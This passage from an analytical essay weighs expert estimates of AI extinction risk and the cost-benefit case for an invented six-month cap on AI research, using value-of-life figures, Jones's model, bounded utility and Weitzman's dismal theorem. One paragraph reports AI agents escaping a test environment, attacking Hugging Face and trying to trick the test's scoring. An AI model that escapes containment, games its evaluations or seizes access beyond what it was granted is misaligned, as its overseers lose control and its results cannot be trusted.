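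The main question was how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", a wording that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes from the 2023 round. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18%. About a quarter of the researchers gave at least 25%, and a quarter gave 1% or less. The commentator Richard Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, concludes from this spread that the field can't agree on anything.

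The outcome in that question is close to existential catastrophe, but the question sets no deadline and doesn't specify what governments will do. A researcher who answers 5% may be assuming that governments will step in in time, a point one reader of Hanania's essay made about optimistic forecasts in general. The baseline is the risk without escalation, so it could be higher than the survey figure. It could also be lower, because the survey covers every way AI could ruin humanity, at any time, and the cap addresses only one of them.

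Researchers' answers may depend on how the organisers phrase the question. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the method, and four versions of the extinction question drew similar answers in 2023. But in the latest survey, researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2098 as the equivalent year for automating every occupation. The two events ought to happen close together, and the organisers don't know why the answers are 56 years apart. People whose dates shift by half a century between similar questions probably don't have a precise probability of extinction in mind either.

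The low response rate may also bias the results, since people who worry about AI may be more willing to answer. AI Impacts found in 2023 that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates, but that doesn't show whether worried and unworried people did. Self-selection can have a large effect. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, people who came to a public event at Harvard gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before it began. The AI Impacts sample also probably underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less.

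In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited a different group of 272 experts from 37 countries for a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025. In a Delphi study, participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. For each type of risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. On average, they put the probability of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 at 21.5% (95% interval 16.9% to 26.4%). The average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 types of risk.

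These figures are weak evidence about extinction, because the study defined "catastrophic" as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm to things like democracy. The six-month cap in the invented case would cost $300 billion, so it would count as a catastrophe by the financial measure. Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from $10 billion because some risks already cause more damage than that every year.

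Forecasting tournaments give much lower figures. Saeri and colleagues cite estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for the chance of a catastrophe that kills about 800 million people by 2030. They acknowledge that specialists in a risk often give higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. That may be because specialists know more, or because people choose to study the things that frighten them.

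| Who answered | Outcome | By when | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No deadline | Median 10%, mean 18% |
| Delphi experts | Over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar harm, from dangerous capabilities | 2030 | Mean 21.5% |
| Tournament forecasters | About 800 million deaths | 2030 | 0.01% to 0.35% |
| Participants in one tournament | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | About 3% |

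None of these questions is specifically about automated AI research. The closest evidence is *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, for which Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, some of whom they found through papers and workshops on self-improving AI, so the sample leans towards people who already took the idea seriously. The interviews also produced no probabilities, and a risk can be among the most severe without being likely.

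Some AI researchers put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews with twelve current and former staff of leading AI companies. In the interviews, Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the odds of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10% and called that absurdly high. The interviewers admit that they approached people they knew and that those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview.

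A government can't get an independent opinion by asking a chatbot. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models and concluded that their answers probably echo published expert polls.

Even the lowest figure in the table, 0.01%, is a trillion times the probability that Pascal gave to his mugger keeping his promise. Anyone who dismisses the whole subject as a bet on absurdly small odds has to believe that nearly every group that has tried to estimate the risk is wrong by many orders of magnitude. That is possible, because no catastrophe of this kind has ever happened, so the estimates can't be checked against one.

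### Can a government rely on these numbers?

Some experts refuse to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely one is before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors in Gothenburg said 60–80%, others called the risk low, and a third group said far too little is known to make an estimate. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, but also that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", as quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

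Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for refusing in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They consider three ways to justify a probability:

1. **Past cases.** A car insurer can count accidents among similar drivers. Nobody has a set of past events that resembles an AI catastrophe closely enough to count.
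2. **Theory.** Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from the laws of motion, even for an asteroid that has never hit anything. No theory of AI is good enough to support a similar calculation.
3. **Judgement.** Forecasters can still offer a hunch in the form of a number, but a government then needs a reason to trust the hunch.

A good track record would be such a reason, but Narayanan and Kapoor think it can't help much here. Forecasters earn their records on elections, wars and economic data, where the outcome is soon known and the odds are moderate. Suppose one forecaster says a disaster has a 1% chance and another says 0.01%. If nothing happens, as both expect, the result hardly favours either forecaster. Even the first would expect only about one disaster in a hundred independent cases of this kind.

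Their other objection concerns legitimacy. A government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and "a panel of experts felt that the risk was 10%" is a poor reason, especially when the restrictions are burdensome. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible, and oppose restrictions on AI development that only a high probability could justify.

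One common reply is that subjective estimates are the best available. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the field, concedes that nobody has access to an objective probability of AI doom but still calls expert estimates important inputs to policy. This reply is weak on its own, because the lack of a better estimate doesn't make a bad one good enough to justify a $300 billion policy.

A better reply is that a government can't avoid taking a position on the probability. If it counts 10^12 future lives, as in the most modest future considered earlier, the cap is worth its cost whenever it reduces the risk by at least 1 in 43 million. The cap averts 2% of the baseline risk, so a government that follows expected value and refuses the cap is in effect claiming that the baseline risk is below about 1 in 870,000. Narayanan and Kapoor's own argument implies that nobody can justify that much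 confidence. They can answer that the government shouldn't follow expected value, but then the dispute is about the decision rule rather than the probability.

Defenders of the estimates also point out that an unreliable number may be too low. An official who thinks the 0.4% baseline is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low should use the average, about 2%, and so expect a larger loss. A sceptic should deny that the two errors are equally likely. Officials hear about only a few of the catastrophes people imagine, and they hear most about those with alarming estimates. These estimates will tend to be too high, for the same reason that the winner of an auction tends to have overestimated the prize. If so, an official should lower the figure, but nobody knows by how much.

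Narayanan and Kapoor give a good reason not to treat 10% as a measurement, but their argument is not evidence that the true risk is close to zero. It counts most against the most intrusive responses. Field and colleagues found that almost all the researchers they interviewed favoured transparency-based measures, but the interviewees were split over whether regulators should set red lines. Reporting rules make sense whether the risk is 0.01% or 20%, and they produce evidence that would help to narrow that range.

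### Thorstad's doubts

David Thorstad, the philosopher who objected earlier to the huge estimates of future lives, also thinks the probabilities are too high. He doubts particular steps in the argument, which is more useful to a regulator than a general complaint that the probabilities are unreliable.

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, Thorstad argues that forecasts of runaway self-improvement rest on inadequately supported growth assumptions. He cites physical limits as well as the diminishing returns and bottlenecks that Chan and colleagues acknowledge. He also notes that very large increases in computing power have produced much smaller gains in intelligence. He thinks people who make such an ambitious claim need to give strong evidence for it, and that the standard philosophical arguments don't provide it.

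Thorstad wrote before METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. That finding weakens any suggestion that AI can't speed up AI research, but his main objection still holds because the evidence doesn't yet show that the loop can sustain itself. In the invented case, this doubt applies to the 10% probability that the warning is true.

Thorstad also has doubts that apply to the 4% probability that a true warning leads to catastrophe. Many arguments for AI catastrophe start from the observation that power is useful for almost any goal, so a capable system would have a reason to seek it. In a series of blog posts on exaggerated risks, Thorstad has objected that this falls far short of showing that AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity and would succeed.

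In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which bears on the first half of that gap. SMARTmania reports that around 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, mainly to find out how the test was scored and trick it. The agents sought access that nobody had given them, in pursuit of a trivial goal, but they did not try to take control on the scale that an existential catastrophe requires. Someone who shares Thorstad's view could therefore reasonably raise their estimate a little and still think 4% is too high.

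### What critics mean by "Pascalian"

Arguments over whether AI risk is Pascalian often go nowhere because the word covers three complaints. The critic may mean that the probability is small, that it has no solid basis, or that the proposed action barely changes it. Any of these can be true without the others:

| Case | Is the probability small? | Is it ungrounded? | Does the action barely change it? |
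|---|---|---|---|
| The mugger's threat | Yes | Yes | No, paying supposedly removes the threat |
| A planet-killing asteroid this century | Yes, about 1 in 1.5 million | No, it comes from the record of past impacts | No, a working deflection system could avert most of it |
| One vote in a close national election | No, either side may win | No, polls and past results support it | Yes |
| The six-month cap | No, the baseline risk is 0.4% | Largely | Yes, it falls to 0.392% |

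The asteroid's probability is by far the smallest of the last three, yet few people think that astronomers who search for asteroids have fallen for a Pascal's mugging. The astronomers can explain where their number comes from. This suggests that many critics who call AI risk Pascalian care less about the size of the probability than about its source. Replying that experts put the risk at 10% answers a complaint about size, but these critics would see only a larger number with the same lack of support. They will want evidence about mechanisms, such as METR's measurements or the record of what AI agents do when they escape their limits.

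Voting shows why the third complaint is separate. A voter's preferred candidate may have an even chance of winning, but one vote is unlikely to decide the election.

Tarsney's distinction between a small probability and a small difference in probability makes this precise. Consider two choices:

- **A small probability.** A government can save one person for certain, or take a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving 2,000 people who will otherwise die.
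- **A small difference.** The 2,000 people already have a 50% chance of surviving. The government can save one other person for certain, or raise the chance for the 2,000 to 50.1%.

In both choices, the long shot saves two lives in expectation, against one for the safe option, and has a 99.9% chance of achieving nothing. But the probability of disaster is not tiny in either choice, and in the second the 2,000 people are about as likely to live as to die. Tarsney thinks that anyone who finds it fanatical to take the long shot in the first choice should feel the same way about the second. Existential risk almost always resembles the second choice, because whatever a particular government does, humanity might or might not survive.

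The popular reply that AI risk is too probable to count as Pascalian therefore addresses the baseline risk but not the risk reduction. A government that worries about spending huge sums on something that will almost certainly make no difference has the same worry whether the baseline is 0.4% or 40%. In the invented case, the cap has a 1 in 12,500 chance of making the difference.

That probability is small but not absurd. It is 120 times the chance of a planet-killing asteroid strike this century and 800 billion times the probability in Bostrom's dialogue. A government considering the cap is in a position more like a voter's than Pascal's.

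### What a tenfold error does to the case

The table below changes each of the three inputs tenfold and applies two tests from the previous section. The first, expected value with 10^12 future lives, requires the cap to reduce risk by at least 1 in 43 million. The second, Tarsney's rule of thumb with a spread of one billion lives, makes the cap compulsory at a risk reduction of 1 in 43,000.

| Change | Baseline risk | Risk reduction | Expected value | Tarsney's rule of thumb |
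|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 1 in 12,500 | Impose the cap | Impose the cap |
| Warning is true: 1%, not 10% | 0.04% | 1 in 125,000 | Impose the cap | May refuse |
| True warning leads to catastrophe: 0.4%, not 4% | 0.04% | 1 in 125,000 | Impose the cap | May refuse |
| Share of risk averted: 0.2%, not 2% | 0.4% | 1 in 125,000 | Impose the cap | May refuse |
| All three ten times lower | 0.004% | 1 in 12.5 million | Impose the cap | May refuse |
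| Any one ten times higher | 4%, or 0.4% if the change is in the share averted | 1 in 1,250 | Impose the cap | Impose the cap |

Expected value favors the cap in every row. Even if all three inputs are ten times too high, the cap saves 80,000 lives in expectation and loses 23,000. To reverse this result by changing one input, a critic would have to show that the input is about 3,500 times too high. Another reader of Hanania's essay remarked that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar policies. That is correct for a government that counts future lives and follows expected value, and most of the argument over the exact probability is irrelevant to its decision.

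The probability matters a great deal once a government caps the influence of very unlikely outcomes. Under Tarsney's rule of thumb, being wrong about any input by a factor of about 3.5 makes the cap optional. The middle half of the AI Impacts answers runs from 1% to 25%, a 25-fold range, so the government can't use expert opinion to determine which side of the threshold it is on.

Errors in different inputs also call for different evidence, even when they change the total by the same amount. If the warning is probably false, or a true warning is probably harmless, the government should doubt that the baseline risk, which expert surveys try to estimate, is high. If the cap averts only 0.2% of the risk, the baseline risk is unchanged but the cap is a poor remedy. A critic could accept every alarming estimate in this section and still oppose the cap because it averts so little.

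Surveys have produced very little evidence on how much of the risk a given policy would avert. Saeri and colleagues come closest. Their experts thought that "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts would lower the probability of catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities from 21.5% to about 12%, a cut of over 40%. If the cap averted the same share of the risk, its risk reduction would be about 1 in 570. But the organisers deliberately left the efforts vague and did not ask which ones would work, so each expert may have imagined a different set of policies. A six-month cap in one country is also much narrower than everything that governments and companies might sensibly do.

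## How large are the stakes if only people alive today count?

If a government counts future lives, the cap is worth its cost under almost any assumptions, so many people distrust the calculation. It could instead leave out future lives and ask whether the cap is worth its cost to the people who would pay for it, as regulators have done for decades with seat belts and air pollution.

### How governments price a small risk of death

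As Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, economists base the value of a statistical life on what a typical person would pay to cut their risk of dying this year by a small amount, often 1 in 10,000. US agencies mostly infer this from the extra wages that dangerous jobs pay, while European agencies tend to ask people directly. If a typical person would pay $1,300 for a 1-in-10,000 reduction, then 10,000 people would together pay $13 million to prevent one expected death among them.

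The current value of a statistical life in the Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) is $14.2 million, in 2025 prices. It was $9.1 million for 2012, and the department raises it as prices and real incomes grow. The invented case uses $13 million, which is a little low by this standard. Agencies don't always agree on whether the value should depend on age. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission decided to value a child's life at twice the adult figure, but it dropped that policy in a Federal Register notice (2026) and now uses one value for all ages.

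Presidents have required agencies to do these calculations since Ronald Reagan's 1981 order, according to Janet McCabe (2026) in *EPA's new way of evaluating pollution rules hands deregulators a sledgehammer*. Bill Clinton's 1993 order, which still governs rulemaking, also directs agencies to weigh effects that are "difficult to quantify, but nevertheless essential to consider".

The detailed instructions are in Circular A-4, which the White House budget office wrote in 2003 and replaced in 2023. The 2023 version changed the rules on discounting future effects and on how far to include effects outside the US, as Executive Gov reported. The budget office rescinded it in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The requirement itself remains in place, and in November 2026 two tax researchers were still asking the White House to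 exempt tax and benefit rules from it, in an article excerpted in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (Speck 2026).

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) partly stopped using the method in January 2026, when it said it would no longer put a dollar value on the health benefits of cutting smog and fine particles because the figures conveyed more certainty than was warranted. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) points out that Congress had already told the agency to set many air standards without weighing costs against monetised benefits. The evidence that dirty air kills people is far better than any evidence about AI and extinction, so a government that applied the EPA's position consistently could not put a dollar value on the cap either.

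### The cap without future generations

The cap costs $300 billion, or about $880 for each of 340 million Americans. It cuts each person's risk of dying in an existential catastrophe by 1 in 12,500. At $13 million per statistical life, that reduction is worth $1,040 per person. In total, the cap prevents 27,200 expected American deaths, worth $354 billion.

The break-even risk reduction is about 1 in 15,000, so the cap passes, but only by about 18%. Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the result:

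| Change to the invented case | Benefit to Americans | Worth $300 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $354 billion | Yes |
| $14.2 million per statistical life | $386 billion | Yes |
| $10 million per statistical life | $272 billion | No |
| Catastrophe comes in five years, discounted at 3% a year | $305 billion | Barely |
| Catastrophe comes in five years, discounted at 7% a year | $252 billion | No |
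| Risk reduction is half as large | $177 billion | No |

The two discounted rows matter because the government pays for the cap now, while the catastrophe it might prevent is some years off. Agencies give later benefits less weight, and the White House has told them to use discount rates of both 3% and 7% a year. At 7%, the cap is worth its cost only if the catastrophe would otherwise come within about two and a half years. At 3%, the limit is about five and a half years. An official could therefore decide whether the cap is worth its cost by choosing the discount rate, without any new evidence about AI.

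The calculation also assumes that an existential catastrophe kills everyone. Some would leave people alive, for example under a system they could never remove, and the value of a statistical life doesn't measure that harm. If more than about 15% of existential catastrophes would leave Americans alive, the deaths alone would no longer justify the cap.

### Why leaving out the future may be enough

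Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter at all. They are writing for longtermists, people who particularly care that humanity's long-term future goes well, and they think the usual longtermist argument is the wrong one to make in a democracy.

One calculation starts with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risks over the next century: 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give at least a 17% chance of a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people or more, or about 1.85% per decade. After allowing for survivors and for deaths from other causes, the average American has roughly a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident over the same period.

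Shulman and Thornley then propose a package of measures that includes better vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. Even if each life is valued at only $7 million, the discount rate is 7% and every benefit is delayed to the end of the decade, the package's benefits are worth $646 billion. About 80% of the life-years it saves belong to Americans who are already alive.

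They don't fully defend the 0.1-point reduction, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. They ask readers to imagine many worlds like ours and to agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. If the true reduction were half as large, the package would fail on their most cautious assumptions. It would still pass comfortably with the Transportation Department's main figure for 2021 ($11.8 million) and a 3% discount rate.

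In their view, the longtermist argument "overshoots" because it would have governments impose extreme costs on people today for tiny reductions in risk. Cost-benefit analysis "does not overshoot", because it starts from what citizens would pay for their own safety. The invented case supports this point. With 10^17 future lives at stake, the cap was worth its cost even at a 1 in 3 billion chance that the warning was true. If only living Americans count, the cap at those odds is worth about $1,200 to the whole country.

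Leaving out future people therefore caps the stakes. At $13 million each, the deaths of all 340 million Americans come to about $4.4 quadrillion, so a response that lowers the risk by one in a billion is worth at most $4.4 million. The mugger can no longer enlarge the prize by describing a longer or more populous future, although he can still exaggerate the probability.

Shulman and Thornley's argument gives the cap limited support. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the package, and nothing in it restricts research. They list paying researchers to stay away from risky technologies among the costly policies that a strongly longtermist government might adopt. They also warn that very cautious regulation could deprive people of cures and better goods. A cap could still pass a cost-benefit test, but that would require a separate estimate of its costs and benefits.

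### Jones's estimate for AI

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) applies similar reasoning to AI alone. During Covid-19, the United States gave up nearly 4% of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the average American's share of a year's output. Spread over 20 years, that would justify spending about 5% of output a year, if the spending could remove the whole risk.

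Spending probably can't do that, so Jones builds a model in which a typical person chooses how much income to give up to lower a single risk of extinction. The risk that remains after spending x is

δ(x) = δ₀ × (1 − φ + φ × e^(−αx))

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the largest share of that risk that spending could remove, and α measures how quickly spending removes it. In the main case, the risk is 1% and comes after ten years. Spending could remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's output would remove a quarter of it. Jones gives future generations no value.

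In the model, optimal spending is 15.8% of output every year for ten years. It falls to 8.3% if the risk is only 0.5%, or if a life is worth only $5 million. Counting one future generation the size of today's population raises it to 29.5%. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. Optimal spending averaged 8.1%, and it was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. Most of the runs where it was zero combined a low risk with ineffective spending.

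The 15.8% figure fails a simple cost-benefit check. Ten years of spending at that rate would cost each person about $134,000, but in the model it lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. Jones's equations appear to compare ten years of risk reduction with one year of cost. By his own test, spending anything is worthwhile only if the effectiveness of spending times the value of the lives at stake exceeds 1. He calculates this product as 3 in the main case, but counting all ten years of cost reduces it to 0.3, and the best amount to spend is then zero.

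The random runs have the same problem, so a government shouldn't rely on any of these percentages. The corrected model's recommended figure would be 15.8% again if the risk were 10% instead of 1%. The median answers in the AI Impacts surveys have been 5% or 10%, depending on the round and the exact question, but those answers mostly aren't about the next decade, when Jones's risk arrives. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the right figure was.

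Jones's model is also a useful check on the invented case, in which the cap costs about 1% of a year's US output and averts 2% of the baseline risk. At the rate Jones assumes, the same money would avert only about 0.36% of that risk, and the cap would benefit Americans by about $60 billion. Neither rate is based on data. The cap passes its cost-benefit test only because the case assumes it is more than five times as effective per dollar as Jones's spending.

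The economist Danial Lashkari, in his *Discussion* of the paper, doubts that safety spending can be chosen separately from the pace of AI development, since most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect development. He also points out that the deaths and costs of Covid-19 were well defined, while those of an AI catastrophe are much less so.

### Can a price for small risks be multiplied up?

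The value of a statistical life is estimated from small risks, and the $4.4 quadrillion total is that value multiplied by the entire population. The total is about 150 years of US output, so it can't be what Americans would pay to survive. Most people who would pay $1,300 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death don't have $1.3 million to pay to avoid a 1 in 10 risk. Willingness to pay has to level off as the sums approach what people own.

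This is a serious objection to using the method for responses that remove whole percentage points of risk. Shulman and Thornley say that policies guided by the method tend not to make citizens pay much more than is in their own interests. That is doubtful for responses of this size, since most households could not find Jones's $100,000 per person. The objection hardly affects the cap, because 1 in 12,500 is close to the risks that economists measure and most Americans could pay $880, though reluctantly.

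Another worry is that a catastrophe would kill everyone at once. A car safety rule might prevent 27,200 deaths fairly reliably, while the cap would almost certainly save nobody. Cost-benefit analysis treats the two alike, but a government that would rather be fairly sure of saving somebody could reasonably prefer the car rule.

The wage data could also understate how bad extinction is. A roofer who takes a dangerous job for higher pay expects his children to outlive him, so his wage doesn't reflect how much he would pay to prevent their deaths as well. Lashkari asks whether human extinction is the same as the death of every individual, and most people would say it is worse. Shulman and Thornley make the related point that the EPA and the UK Treasury have recommended higher values for deaths from cancer, which are more unpleasant than accidental ones. Nobody has measured how large either adjustment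 should be for extinction.

### Who gets left out

Counting only Americans omits about 96% of the people who would die. With 8 billion people instead of 340 million, the break-even risk reduction falls to about 1 in 350,000, and the cap passes the cost-benefit test by a factor of more than 20. It would still pass if the warning had a 1% chance of being true rather than 10%. Whether foreigners are counted therefore affects the result more than most disputes about the probabilities do.

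One reason to leave out people abroad is that American taxpayers would bear most of the cost and elect the government to look after their interests. Foreigners also earn less on average, so the American value of a statistical life overstates what they would pay for safety. But the Biden administration counted harm to people abroad when it estimated the damage from carbon dioxide. Shulman and Thornley think there is a good case for doing the same with catastrophes, and suggest that countries could share the cost of measures too expensive for one country. If other countries paid a fifth of the cap's cost, Americans would pay $240 billion for a benefit of $354 billion.

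Future people are harder to include without bringing back the enormous totals. Jones's modest version counts one future generation and values each newborn's life at twice that of a middle-aged adult, which triples the stakes. Applied to the cap, it gives a benefit of about $1.1 trillion, which is still fairly small, but stopping at one generation is arbitrary.

Shulman and Thornley propose counting future people for as much as living citizens are willing to pay on their behalf. US agencies have done this for other moral concerns. The Justice Department, for instance, counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans would each pay $5 a year, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year on projects such as refuges where survivors could rebuild after a disaster. Surveys suggest that such concern can grow. In one, the share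 of people who judged extinction uniquely bad, compared with a disaster that nearly caused it, rose from 23% to 50% when researchers prompted them to think about the long term.

Few supporters of democracy could object to this approach, but it lets whoever persuades the public determine the size of the stakes. It also may not be enough to justify the cap. If the cap averted 1% of the baseline risk rather than 2%, Americans would gain $177 billion and lose $300 billion. To make up the difference, each of them would have to be willing to pay about $360 for the sake of future people.

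### If the risk reduction is half as large

That halving is well within ordinary error. The cap breaks even when it averts 1.7% of the baseline risk, and no evidence about research caps is precise enough to distinguish 1.7% from 2%, or from 0.5%. The government would have the same problem if it trusted the 2% estimate but doubted the warning, since the cap no longer breaks even once the probability that the warning is true drops below about 8.5%.

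Shulman and Thornley give a reason to expect errors in one direction. Safety measures often reduce each other's benefits. In their example, safer laboratory practices or a pathogen-monitoring network alone would halve the risk from engineered pandemics, from 1% to 0.5%. Once the network is running, safer practices would remove only another 0.25 percentage points. They conclude that each extra dollar spent on preventing catastrophes reduces risk by less than the one before.

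Suppose that reporting rules, embedded auditors and more safety research halved the baseline risk to 0.2%, and that the cap still averted 2% of the remaining risk. The cap would then reduce the risk by 1 in 25,000, half as much as it would without those measures. A government that put the cheaper measures in place first, and counted only living Americans, should pay at most $177 billion for the cap.

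## Can a limit on how bad an outcome counts cap the stakes?

A government that counts only living citizens limits the stakes by ignoring most of the people extinction would affect. It could instead count everyone, including future generations, and limit how much any loss can weigh in its decision. Bounded utility does this by scoring outcomes on a scale that approaches a fixed limit as they get better or worse.

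Under expected value, losing ten times as many lives is always ten times as bad. A government with a bounded scale instead converts the number of lives lost into a score between 0 and 1, then multiplies that score by the probability. The score rises in proportion to the number of lives when losses are small, but hardly rises when they are enormous. A government using this scale would not be trapped, as a fanatic would, by endless games like the St. Petersburg gamble. Raising the estimate of future lives from 10^17 to 10^52 would also add almost nothing to an advocate's case.

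### The six-month cap on a bounded scale

One simple scale gives the loss of L lives a score of

1 − e^(−L/K)

Here e is about 2.718, and K is a number of lives that the government chooses. Losing K lives scores 0.63, losing 3K lives scores 0.95, and no loss scores more than 1. A single death scores almost exactly 1/K, so the worst possible catastrophe counts as much as K deaths scored separately and added together.

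The cap costs the equivalent of about 23,000 statistical lives, which scores 0.000023 if K is a billion. Extinction scores at most 1, however large the claimed loss, so the cap is worth its cost only if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 0.000023, or about 1 in 43,000.

| K | Break-even risk reduction for the largest possible loss | Six-month cap (1 in 12,500) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 44 | Fails |
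| 100 million | 1 in 4,300 | Fails |
| About 290 million | 1 in 12,500 | Breaks even |
| 1 billion | 1 in 43,000 | Passes |
| 8 billion | 1 in 350,000 | Passes |
| 1 trillion | 1 in 43 million | Passes |

If K is a million, the cap isn't close. It would fail even if it removed the whole baseline risk of 0.4%, or only 1 in 250.

The bound also partly deals with Yudkowsky's mugger. At $13 million a life, five dollars is worth about 4 ten-millionths of a life. If K is a billion, nobody should hand over five dollars unless the threat has at least a 1 in 2.6 quadrillion chance of being true. Bostrom's Pascal gave his own mugger 1 in 10 quadrillion, so he would keep his money, but he would still pay a slightly more believable mugger to whom he gave 1 in a quadrillion.

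Two modest limits can together remove the margin that remains under either one alone. The capped calculation passed by about 18% when it counted only the 340 million living Americans, and it passes more easily when K is a billion and everyone is counted. If the government counts only Americans and also sets K at a billion, extinction scores 0.29 and the break-even risk reduction is almost exactly 1 in 12,500, which leaves almost no margin.

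### Who could choose K?

We can't infer K from ordinary regulation. A safety rule that saves 200 people is ten times as good as one that saves 20, whether K is a million or a trillion, because the scale is practically linear at that size. Decades of decisions about seat belts and air pollution therefore fit every row of the table equally well.

Only judgements about enormous disasters can distinguish the rows, and those judgements make some values of K look bad. If K is a million, a pandemic that kills 10 million people is 99.995% as bad as human extinction, which hardly anyone believes.

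The values needed to reject the cap because of the bound are also hard to defend. A government would have to hold that extinction, including the loss of everyone who might have lived later, is no worse than 290 million ordinary deaths, which is less than the population of the United States. On this particular scale, it would also have to rate the death of a billion people as 97% as bad as extinction. People who judge extinction uniquely bad, as many did in the survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, would presumably choose a much higher K.

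This gives a rough floor but not a single number. If the warning has a 1% chance of being true, the cap reduces the risk by 1 in 125,000, which fails if K is a billion and passes if K is 8 billion. Both values are defensible. Tarsney holds that rationality permits a range of scales, and economists can't observe the answer in a market. The choice is therefore a political judgement. An agency that chooses K after seeing the probabilities can get whichever answer it wants, but a legislature could choose K openly before any particular warning arrives.

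### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Climate economists have already argued about a number very like K. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asked how much a society should give up today to protect itself against a disaster whose probability it can't measure. His "dismal theorem" implies that, under fairly general conditions, the amount has no upper limit. The argument runs as follows:

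1. An extra dollar matters more to poorer people. Under the standard assumptions Weitzman favours, halving someone's consumption makes an extra dollar four times as valuable to them. As consumption falls towards zero, the value of an extra dollar grows without limit.
2. Suppose possible outcomes follow a bell curve, and everyone knows how wide it is. Extreme losses are then so improbable that they add only a finite amount to the total.
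3. Nobody knows how wide the curve is. People have to estimate its width from a limited record, and allowing for every width it might have produces a curve with fat tails. The new curve looks almost the same in the middle, but the probability of extreme outcomes shrinks much more slowly.
4. Further out in the tail, the value of an extra dollar now rises faster than the probability falls. The sum of all the possibilities is infinite.

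More evidence makes the middle of the probability distribution more accurate but never thins the tail enough, because we have no record of disasters outside all past experience. Weitzman concluded that vague estimates of tiny probabilities deserve more attention than precise ones. On this argument, a sceptic who says the probabilities of an AI catastrophe are guesswork would be giving a reason to spend more.

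Weitzman's own example was extreme warming. He gave a probability of about 5% to warming of more than 10°C over roughly two centuries, and 1% to warming of more than 20°C, but called these estimates unbelievably crude. He also listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen comparable nightmare scenarios, though he felt, on "little more than raw intuition", that climate change was the most worrying.

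An infinite answer is no use to a government, so Weitzman set a minimum level of consumption at which a society dies. This minimum depends on how much the society values its survival, measured in multiples of a year's consumption. The multiple is roughly 100 for one person's life. Weitzman presumed it would be much higher for a whole civilisation, and used 1,000 as an illustration.

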